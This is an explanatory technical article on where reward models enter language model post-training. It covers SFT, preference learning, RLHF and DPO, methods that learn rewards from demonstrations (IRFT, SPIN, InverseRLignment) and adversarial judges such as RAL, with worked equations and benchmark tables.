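# Where reward models belong in language model training: supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning

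## What a reward model does at each stage of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers turn it into an assistant in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which uses most of the computing time. In the shorter stages that follow, called post-training, the model learns to answer questions, write code or refuse certain requests. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how good the response is. Developers normally introduce it late in post-training, after people or other models have compared pairs of responses. Since 2024, several research groups have argued that developers should learn a reward earlier, from the example answers that the model copies at the start of post-training. Others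 dispute this, though their reasons differ considerably.

### The stages in order

The usual order of stages goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Tülu 3*, an openly documented post-training recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) write that early work followed InstructGPT in fine-tuning first on example answers and then on preferences. Their own recipe adds a last stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers that score well.

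Few developers publish their data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models, including a reasoning model called Olmo 3 Think. The first 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train, including about nine days of post-training. The last column of the table gives the amount of data at each stage.

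| Stage | Data | What training optimises | Reward model present? | Size in Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Crawled text, scientific papers | Probability of the next token | No | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Demonstrations: a prompt with one answer to copy | Probability of the demonstrated answer | No | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference learning | Preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as better | Probability of the recorded choices | Yes, as a separate network or inside the language model itself | 200,000 pairs |
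| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with answers sampled from the model | Expected reward, often minus a penalty for drifting | Yes in the classic recipe; programs and judge models now often replace it | About 105,000 prompts |

The order is a simplification. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, then RL, then another round of SFT on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again.

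### Copying demonstrations

RL researchers call the system that chooses actions a policy, and the word has carried over to language models. Here the policy, written π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the demonstrated responses in a dataset *D* as probable as possible:

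$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is ordinary maximum likelihood, which also minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' distribution, π^E, to the model's, π_θ. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero only when the two coincide. Here it is the average, over demonstrators' answers, of log π^E minus log π_θ. Training cannot change log π^E, so minimising the divergence has the same solution as maximising likelihood. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from this equivalence. Because the average is over demonstrators' answers only, the answers the model itself would write don't enter the calculation.

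In the older literature on robots and driving, this method is called behaviour cloning. Researchers collect pairs of situations and expert actions and fit a policy to them by supervised learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classes both pretraining and SFT as behaviour cloning, since both train a model to predict the next token of text written by others.

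In behaviour cloning, the learner trains on situations the expert reached, but once deployed it acts in situations its own earlier actions produced. One mistake can therefore lead to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are more likely. With an error rate ε over T steps, the best bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as T²ε. It grows only as Tε if the learner trains on situations it reaches itself and an expert supplies the right action in each. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. These are worst-case bounds and do not measure how often a real language model makes mistakes.

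Training is on-policy when it uses responses sampled from the current model. SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations is off-policy, and most RL on language models is on-policy or close to it.

### Learning from comparisons

Writing a good answer takes an annotator more time and skill than picking the better of two, which is one reason developers collect preferences at all. To turn choices into scores they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has some hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of an annotator preferring the first response depends on the gap between the two rewards:

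$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the first answer is preferred about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Preferences therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant matters below.

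A reward model trained this way is normally a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Its training loss on a pair is −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the other). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 1.31 if they preferred the second, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most effect on training. The Bradley–Terry form is an assumption about how people choose. Sun and van der Schaar note that researchers adopted it largely on heuristic grounds, and that a plain classifier of good and bad responses can do better when the labels are noisy.

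### Reinforcement learning and where its reward comes from

In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers freeze the reward model and train the policy to score well on it without moving far from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

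The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason concerns over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The objective averages over the policy's own samples, whereas SFT averages over the demonstrators' answers. Because sampling a token is a discrete step, developers cannot simply differentiate through it, so they use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which sample responses, score them and raise or lower their probabilities accordingly.

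The *r* in the formula need not come from a learned model. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, and Lambert and colleagues introduced their last stage as training on such rewards instead of a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues compute the reward differently for each kind of task. For mathematics, a script compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, the reward depends on the test cases that the code passes. For precise instructions ("exactly three paragraphs"), a set of functions checks each constraint. General chat has no such check, so another language model judges the response and returns a score between 0 and 1, sometimes after comparing it with a reference answer. They also dropped the KL penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

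Open-ended tasks still rely on learned judgement. One common method splits quality into explicit criteria, called a rubric, and has a judge model assess each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this makes training depend heavily on how good the judge is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops separate scalar reward models altogether. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades responses against rubrics, and RL trains its grading along with its answering. The reward is therefore still learned, and the pipeline still uses a small amount of human annotation.

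*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments that separately varied the training prompts and the source of the reward, which was either a reward model or a verifier. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on either factor. Training on chat prompts with a reward model produced nearly the same gains as training on mathematics prompts with a verifier. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and performance with a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts. The experiments covered single-turn answers without extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the long reasoning traces of current systems.

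### The reward inside the policy

A reward can also exist without any separate network to compute it. The argument starts from the KL-regularised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form. Call it π_r. The rest is two steps of algebra:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$$\log \pi_r(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

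$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here *Z(x)* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first line holds because, for any policy π, the objective equals β log *Z(x)* minus β times the KL divergence from π to π_r. This divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π_r, so the objective is maximized there.

The reward equals β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing the *Z(x)* in that term would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues replaced *r* in the reward model's loss with the log-ratio. The resulting method, direct preference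 optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 2 and 1, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives them 73% and 27%, so the log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. Both are below the original rewards by log *Z* = 1.62, but this offset cancels when we subtract one log-ratio from the other, so the gap is still exactly 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would give the first answer more than 99.99%, and with β at 10, only 52.5%.

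Much of the later dispute depends on the distinction between explicit and implicit rewards. An explicit reward model is a separately trained network that scores responses and stays fixed while RL changes the policy. An implicit reward is the log-ratio β log(π/π_ref), which is computed from the policy and the reference model and so changes whenever the policy does. How well an implicit reward substitutes for an explicit reward model is an empirical question. Any policy is optimal for the implicit reward computed from it, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. The formula alone therefore cannot show that the reward is good or that it tracks anything people care about.

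### Why demonstrations go without one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward under which an expert's behaviour would be optimal, usually while training a policy on that reward at the same time. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward. The same behaviour can be optimal under many rewards. For example, a reward that gives every response the same score makes any behaviour optimal. Practical methods therefore need further assumptions to choose one reward. Sun and van der Schaar also count RLHF and DPO as IRL because both infer a hidden objective from human feedback, though the term more often refers to learning from demonstrations.

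Li and colleagues observed that standard practice learns a reward model, explicit or implicit, from human preference data but not from human demonstrations. Both carry information about what people want, so it is unclear whether there is a good reason for the difference.

Preference learning may add to SFT because a preference pair includes a worse answer, which a demonstration lacks and the Bradley–Terry loss requires. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that had already been through SFT and continued SFT on responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. The checkpoint's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired the same responses with poor ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and ran DPO, the score rose to 72.9. They suspect that the strong model's answers were no longer better than those the checkpoint had already learned to copy,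 so it could learn only from the contrast between the paired answers. But the comparison changes both the data and the objective, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from learning a reward or just from having bad answers to move away from.

Li and colleagues conclude that the difference in treatment is a mistake, and they train a reward on demonstrations by using the policy's own responses as the missing worse answers. Others reply that SFT already learns a reward, which can be computed from the model's probabilities, so a separate reward network is redundant. A third group would leave likelihood training unchanged and use reward scores to choose its data. The Olmo team did something similar when it generated up to 16 solutions to a coding problem and kept those that passed the tests, although a program did the scoring instead of a reward model. The most sceptical researchers think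 developers should avoid learned rewards where they can and rely on demonstrations and on answers that a program can check, because a policy trained hard against a learned reward will exploit its errors.

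## The case for learning a reward from demonstrations

Someone who writes an answer chooses it over many others they could have written. Li and colleagues therefore hold that a demonstration expresses a preference, even though nobody recorded the alternatives. They acknowledge that a demonstration, unlike a preference pair, contains no explicit comparison, but argue that the comparison is implicit and that a reward model may be able to recover it.

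Li and colleagues also expect a reward to help when a model's own earlier mistakes make it drift away from its training data, as happens in behaviour cloning. A reward model can score any answer, including the policy's own, so a policy trained on those scores also gets feedback in situations its training data doesn't cover. They note that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can beat behaviour cloning by a large margin in other areas of reinforcement learning.

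This argument applies only partly to language models. The better error bound assumes an expert who corrects the learner in whatever state it reaches, and no one does this when a language model is trained from demonstrations. The learned reward takes the expert's place, so any benefit depends on whether it accurately scores answers that no one demonstrated.

Demonstrations don't include worse answers to compare against, so Li and colleagues use the model's own answers for this. To test whether the comparison teaches a model about real preferences, they used Anthropic-HH, a public set of dialogues with a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. They trained models on the preferred replies alone, then measured the probability each model gave to both replies in held-out dialogues. The SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected replies, while the models trained with their two reward-learning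 methods gave higher probability to the preferred ones. A reply's probability also falls with its length, so the absolute gaps are hard to interpret, but the three models can still be compared because they were scored on the same replies.

### The two-level problem

With no recorded choices to fit, Li and colleagues judge a reward by the policy it leads to. They look for the reward r_θ whose best policy makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible:

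$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi^E(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first line is the SFT objective and the second is the RLHF objective. Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters. The policy has no parameters of its own, because the reward and the reference model determine it completely.

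Solving one optimisation problem inside another usually requires second derivatives, which are too expensive for a large network. The known form of the best policy offers a way round this. It gives log π_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r_θ(x,y)/β − log Z(x), and training cannot change the first term. The last term, log Z(x), is the highest value that any policy can reach on the inner problem, divided by β. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negated expression, so the two levels collapse into one:

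$$\max_\theta \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi^E,\; \tilde y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The policy's answer, ỹ, takes the place of the rejected answer in preference learning. The inner minimisation is ordinary RLHF. The outer maximisation raises the reward of demonstrated answers and lowers the reward of the policy's current answers.

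Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the demonstrations always use the third. If all rewards start at zero and the reference model gives the answers equal probability, the policy initially produces each one a third of the time. The demonstrated answer makes up all of the data but only a third of the samples, so training pushes its reward up with a strength of 2/3 and pushes each of the other two down with a strength of 1/3. The push weakens as the policy shifts towards the demonstrated answer, but it disappears only when the policy produces nothing else.

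### Why the three-answer policy stays soft

Li and colleagues use this three-answer case to argue that their formulation produces a less extreme policy than SFT. SFT gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1 and the others 0. In their version the reward must lie between 0 and some maximum R, so the best it can do is give R to the demonstrated answer and 0 to the other two. The resulting probabilities are:

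$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}},\qquad \pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

(The published table has 2 instead of 1 in the second numerator, which would make the probabilities sum to more than 1.) With R/β = 2, the demonstrated answer gets a probability of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each.

| R/β | Demonstrated answer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
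| 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | less than 0.0001 |
| SFT | 1 | 0 |

They see this softness as an advantage when fine-tuning a capable pretrained model, which presumably contains useful knowledge that a small set of demonstrations leaves out. It would also limit the damage from a bad demonstration. But the softness comes entirely from the cap on the reward. As R/β grows, the policy approaches the SFT solution, and without a cap it can settle only there. A developer could get the same 0.79 from SFT by limiting how far training may shift the probability of one answer relative to another. Neither of the algorithms that Li and colleagues propose includes a step that enforces a cap, so the example is weak evidence of how those algorithms behave.

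### RFT: a separate reward model

Their first algorithm, Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), uses separate networks for the reward model and the policy and trains them in turn for T rounds. In each round, the current policy first answers the training prompts. The reward model then takes K gradient steps, each raising the score of a demonstrated answer and lowering the score of the policy's answer to the same prompt. Finally, PPO trains the policy on the updated reward.

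Li and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of their objective shrinks on the order of 1/√(TK) + 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, so the procedure approaches a point where further small changes bring no improvement. They concede that it is unclear what policy this point corresponds to. Because the 1/T term shrinks only as the number of rounds grows, the theorem guarantees very little about their RFT experiment, which ran a single round, training the reward model on the whole dataset before switching to PPO once.

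For the test, they used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, as the policy and Pythia-1B as the reward model. They first fine-tuned the policy on all 160,000 preferred replies in Anthropic-HH. They then used a public 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained to rate helpfulness and harmlessness, to select the 10,000 highest-scoring replies. They trained one copy of the fine-tuned policy on these replies with more SFT and another with RFT. The RFT model had a higher average score than the SFT model, and its answers won more often when the two were compared prompt by prompt.

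The scores, however, came from the same 7-billion-parameter model that had selected the training data. SFT used the same 10,000 replies, so the selection helped both methods, though probably not equally. RFT trained a reward model to distinguish replies the scorer had rated highly from ordinary model output. In effect, the reward model learned to approximate the scorer, and RFT then optimised the policy against it. A test with an unrelated scorer or human raters would show whether the answers had improved more broadly.

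### IRFT and self-play

The second algorithm, Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT), drops the separate reward network. Li and colleagues use the policy's implicit reward instead, as DPO does. Each training step takes a demonstrated answer *y* and an answer ỹ that the model wrote to the same prompt, and minimises

$$\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right),\qquad \ell(z)=\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right)$$

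This is exactly the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, had already derived this loss differently. Their method, SPIN, is a game between two versions of one model. The older version, the opponent, generates answers meant to pass for demonstrations. The newer version, the main player, learns a function *f* that scores demonstrations above the opponent's answers. The next opponent is a policy that scores well on *f* while a KL penalty keeps it near the current opponent. The best such policy again has a known form, which makes *f* equal to a log-ratio, so training the main player and producing the next opponent become a single step.

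Chen and colleagues apply the curved function ℓ to the gap between the two scores instead of maximising the gap itself, because the gap has no upper limit and training could widen it forever by driving the score of the model's own answers towards minus infinity. The slope of ℓ falls from 1/2 when the gap is zero to less than 1/20 when it reaches 3, so the pressure fades once the model can tell a pair apart. A linear loss would also reduce the update to that of ordinary SFT when the answers are freshly sampled.

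SPIN and IRFT differ mainly in how often they sample. In the code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released, the model answers all the training prompts, then trains on the resulting pairs for several passes before writing new answers. In Li and colleagues' notation, this is IRFT with T = 1, where K covers the whole training run. Setting T = 5 splits the data into five portions, and the model writes new answers before training on each one, so it trains against more recent versions of itself. Over several rounds, the match between SPIN and IRFT is less exact, because SPIN replaces the reference model with the latest version every round, whereas the IRFT formula keeps it fixed. The SPIN code also mixes in answers from the previous round.

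According to Chen and colleagues, SPIN's objective reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution equals that of the demonstrations, which is also the optimum for SFT. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, both methods would learn the same distribution, so any advantage for SPIN must come from how training behaves on limited data before reaching the optimum. The shared optimum also limits both methods to the demonstrators' level, since a model that reaches it only reproduces their answers.

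### How much the benchmarks moved

Both groups trained on 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and evaluated on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Li and colleagues started from Pythia-1.4B and Zephyr-7B, a model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. The table groups their averages by the number of passes over the data, because some runs trained for twice as long as others.

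| Method | Times the model wrote new answers | Passes over the data | Pythia-1.4B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 0 | 2 | 37.27 | not in this comparison |
| SPIN, one round | 1 | 2 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| IRFT | 5 | 2 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| IRFT | 8 | 2 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 2 | 4 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT | 10 | 4 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| IRFT | 16 | 4 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

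The best IRFT run beat SFT by 0.42 points on Pythia. On Zephyr, the best run gained 1.55 points over the starting model but only 0.01 over SPIN. Two of the four IRFT settings did worse than SPIN at the same training length. Li and colleagues report the best of several settings and give no error bars for the averages, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. They recommend T = 5 as a default and suspect that more frequent sampling adds variance.

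The Zephyr comparison has no SFT row. Li and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, say that further SFT would only harm a model that has already been through it. Results in their appendix suggest otherwise. They repeated the experiment with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights alone. SFT raised the average from 59.48 to 59.86, SPIN to 60.13 and IRFT to 60.87. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a contrast with the model's own answers helps a 7-billion-parameter model more than extra SFT does. About three-fifths of IRFT's one-point lead over SFT came from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

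The leaderboard is also a poor test of the argument about drift. Five of its six benchmarks check which of several fixed options the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never has to continue its own text. Only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires a written solution. In the LoRA experiment, SFT scored 34.95 on GSM8K and IRFT scored 35.25, both about three points above the starting model, so SFT achieved nearly all of the gain without any contrast.

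Chen and colleagues reported much larger gains for SPIN. Over four rounds, the leaderboard average rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Continued SFT on the same data stopped improving the model or made it worse. SPIN also matched a version of the model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional preference pairs. They also found that more passes over one round's answers did not substitute for new rounds. Because MT-Bench requires the model to write its own text, the MT-Bench result fits the drift argument better than the leaderboard averages do.

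Part of the difference between the two papers comes from the starting model. Zephyr's developers replaced the SFT checkpoint shortly after Chen and colleagues ran their experiments. SPIN's largest gain had been on GSM8K, from 26.76 to 35.10. When Li and colleagues tested both checkpoints with the same evaluation software, the old one scored 26.23 on GSM8K and the new one 34.19, so a revised SFT recipe had produced almost the same improvement without any self-play. However, the new checkpoint's average across all benchmarks was slightly lower, at 57.85 against 58.54.

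Benchmark averages don't show whether these methods learn a good reward, which is the central claim. Li and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward ranked the preferred answer first on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs that they had not used for training. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. The implicit reward was right on 42.6% of pairs for the SFT model, 42.8% for SPIN and 55.6% for IRFT. More frequent sampling evidently helped, though 55.6% is still weak for a reward model. SPIN improved on the benchmarks even though its implicit reward did worse than guessing, so its gains are hard to attribute to a reward that captures general preferences.

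### Contrasting two versions of the model instead

RFT, IRFT and SPIN all compare demonstrations directly with the model's own output. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, also aim to learn a reward from demonstrations, but think this comparison is a mistake when the reward is a separate model. The demonstrator is usually a person or a stronger model, whose writing differs from the learner's in vocabulary and format as well as in quality. A classifier trained to tell them apart can succeed by detecting the style, and a policy trained on its scores would then learn to imitate that style, a problem Sun and van der Schaar call heterogeneity.

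Sun and van der Schaar's solution is to keep the demonstrator's text out of the reward model's training data. They first run ordinary SFT on the demonstrations. Both the initial model and the SFT model then answer the training prompts, and a classifier is trained to recognise the SFT model's answers. Since one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the main difference between their answers should be whatever SFT taught. The reward is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. Developers can use it to train the policy with PPO or, as in most of the experiments, to pick the best of N answers sampled from the SFT model. Either way, the reward favours answers that go further in the direction SFT had already moved the model. They call this extrapolation and hope it will get them past the ceiling that limits SPIN.

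Their case against stopping at SFT also differs from Li and colleagues'. The divergence that SFT minimises is an average over the demonstrators' answers, so it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to anything they wrote. This leads the model to spread its probability widely, which can include mediocre answers. The reverse divergence is an average over the model's own answers and penalises it for writing things the demonstrators wouldn't, which pushes it towards a narrower range of typical answers. Computing the reverse divergence requires the demonstrators' probabilities, which nobody knows, but a classifier can estimate what is missing. If this account is right, a reward should add little where only a few kinds of answer are acceptable and more where many are.

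Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-2 for experiments on the harmlessness portion of Anthropic-HH and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for the helpfulness portion. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. In the harmlessness task, they compared several ways of building the reward model. Each resulting reward model chose the best of N answers from the SFT model, and a separate public reward model scored the chosen answers. That public model gave the GPT-4 demonstrations an average score of 1.704 and the SFT model's answers, without any selection, an average of 1.785.

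| What the reward model learned to prefer | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model's answers over initial model's | 1.901 | 2.171 | 2.333 |
| Demonstrations over initial model's answers | 1.691 | 1.506 | 1.330 |
| Demonstrations over SFT model's answers | 1.664 | 1.420 | 1.306 |
| Preferred over rejected answers in human preference pairs | 1.856 | 2.020 | 2.058 |

Both reward models trained directly on the demonstrations selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew. This is over-optimisation. With more candidates, the models more reliably selected answers that had the right surface features and little else. Answers selected using the contrast between the two model versions kept improving up to N = 50, and this method outperformed the reward model trained on human preferences.

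These results raise a problem for RFT, because Li and colleagues trained its reward model to prefer demonstrations over the output of a model that had already been through SFT, and this pairing did worst in Sun and van der Schaar's comparison. RFT's reported gains may be due to its demonstrations having been selected for high scores, which made quality one of the differences between them and the model's output. The results are less damaging to IRFT and SPIN, which don't use a frozen classifier to rank answers. Sun and van der Schaar also ran DPO with the GPT-4 demonstrations as preferred answers and the initial model's answers as rejected ones, and on both tasks it did better than DPO on the human preference pairs.

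They also asked GPT-4 to compare answers, counting a win only if it chose the same answer in both orders of presentation.

| Best-of-N with the demonstration-based reward, against | Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| SFT model | Helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Best-of-N with a preference-based reward | Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
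| Best-of-N with a preference-based reward | Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The larger margin over SFT on helpfulness fits their account, since helpful answers vary more than refusals do, but the reward learned from human preferences did slightly better there. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured a reward derived from its own answers. The comparison with SFT also mostly measures the benefit of choosing among many candidates, which any decent reward model makes possible. The same applies to the comparison with SPIN on harmlessness. Three rounds of SPIN scored 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769, slightly below plain SFT, but SPIN did not select among candidates.

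Sun and van der Schaar also tested a reward that needs no separate network. An ideal classifier for telling the SFT model's answers from those of the initial model, π_0, would output log π_SFT(y|x) − log π_0(y|x). This log-ratio is the SFT model's implicit reward, measured against the initial model. They computed it directly from the two models' probabilities and used it to choose answers in the harmlessness task. It scored 2.383 at N = 50, against 2.333 for the trained classifier. They kept the classifier mainly because it needs less memory and computation.

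## Judges trained to tell demonstrations from model output

Sun and van der Schaar kept their reward classifiers fixed after training, whereas adversarial methods keep training the classifier, usually called a discriminator or judge, alongside the policy. The judge learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's current answers, and the policy receives a reward for answers that the judge classifies as demonstrations. If the policy finds a surface feature that raises its score, answers with that feature soon enter the judge's training data, labelled as model output, and the feature should stop raising the score.

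### Why the judge has to keep moving

The design comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016 and tested on control problems. It alternates between training a judge *D* and training the policy. The judge learns to classify by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\big]$$

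and the policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with the judge's output as its reward. For a given policy π, the best possible judge is

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{\pi^E(y\mid x)}{\pi^E(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Once the policy matches the demonstrators, this equals 1/2 for every answer.

Suppose demonstrators greet a user with "Hello" 60% of the time and "Hi" 40%, while the policy uses each greeting half the time. The ideal judge scores "Hello" at 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 and "Hi" at 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, so the policy shifts towards "Hello", as it should. If the judge then stayed fixed, "Hello" would always score higher and the policy would end up saying nothing else. A judge retrained on that policy's output would score "Hello" at 0.38 and "Hi" at 1, which would push the policy back towards "Hi".

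Methods differ in how they turn the judge's output into a reward. For the ideal judge, the log-odds, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), equal log π^E − log π. Their average over the policy's answers is minus the reverse KL divergence, the one Sun and van der Schaar wanted to minimise. But log-odds have no limits, and a few extreme values can make training noisy. Using *D* itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1. With the ideal judge, the policy's average reward on a prompt is then

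$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D^*(x,y)\big]=\frac12-\frac14\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi^E(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi^E(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when the two distributions are equal.

Early applications of these ideas to text used recurrent networks and small pretrained models. TextGAIL (2021) measured the quality and diversity of the text and also trained the policy directly on the demonstrations. Training a model that reasons before it answers in this way would require demonstrations of reasoning, which most collections of good answers lack. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which uses demonstrations only to train the judge.

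### The RAL training loop

RAL needs prompts that each come with a demonstrated final answer. At every step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The judge, a separate language model, reads the prompt and one answer, then outputs a single token, A for a demonstration or B for model output. The reward is the probability the judge gives to A, so two answers that would both be labeled B can receive different rewards, such as 0.10 and 0.35.

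The judge never reads the policy's reasoning. The demonstrations contain none, so a visible reasoning trace would identify an answer as the policy's, and the judge could ignore the answer's content. To keep reasoning out of the answer field, Bou and colleagues give badly formatted outputs a reward of zero and leave them out of the judge's training data. Training still updates the policy on its whole output, so reasoning that leads to well-rewarded answers becomes more likely.

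The policy trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. RAL also keeps the usual KL penalty. The judge trains by ordinary classification on demonstrations and fresh answers from the policy.

A judge that becomes too accurate too quickly may leave the policy with no useful signal. RAL therefore skips judge updates while a running average of the judge's accuracy is above a threshold, set at 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, depending on the task, the judge trains anyway so that it keeps up with the policy.

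For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues added two more safeguards. A replay buffer mixed answers from the last 500 policy batches into the judge's training data, so the judge would still detect tricks the policy had used earlier. They also kept a second, averaged copy of the judge to compute the rewards. Each update moved this copy only 0.5% of the way towards the newly trained weights, which smoothed sudden changes in the reward.

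### Matching a program that checks answers

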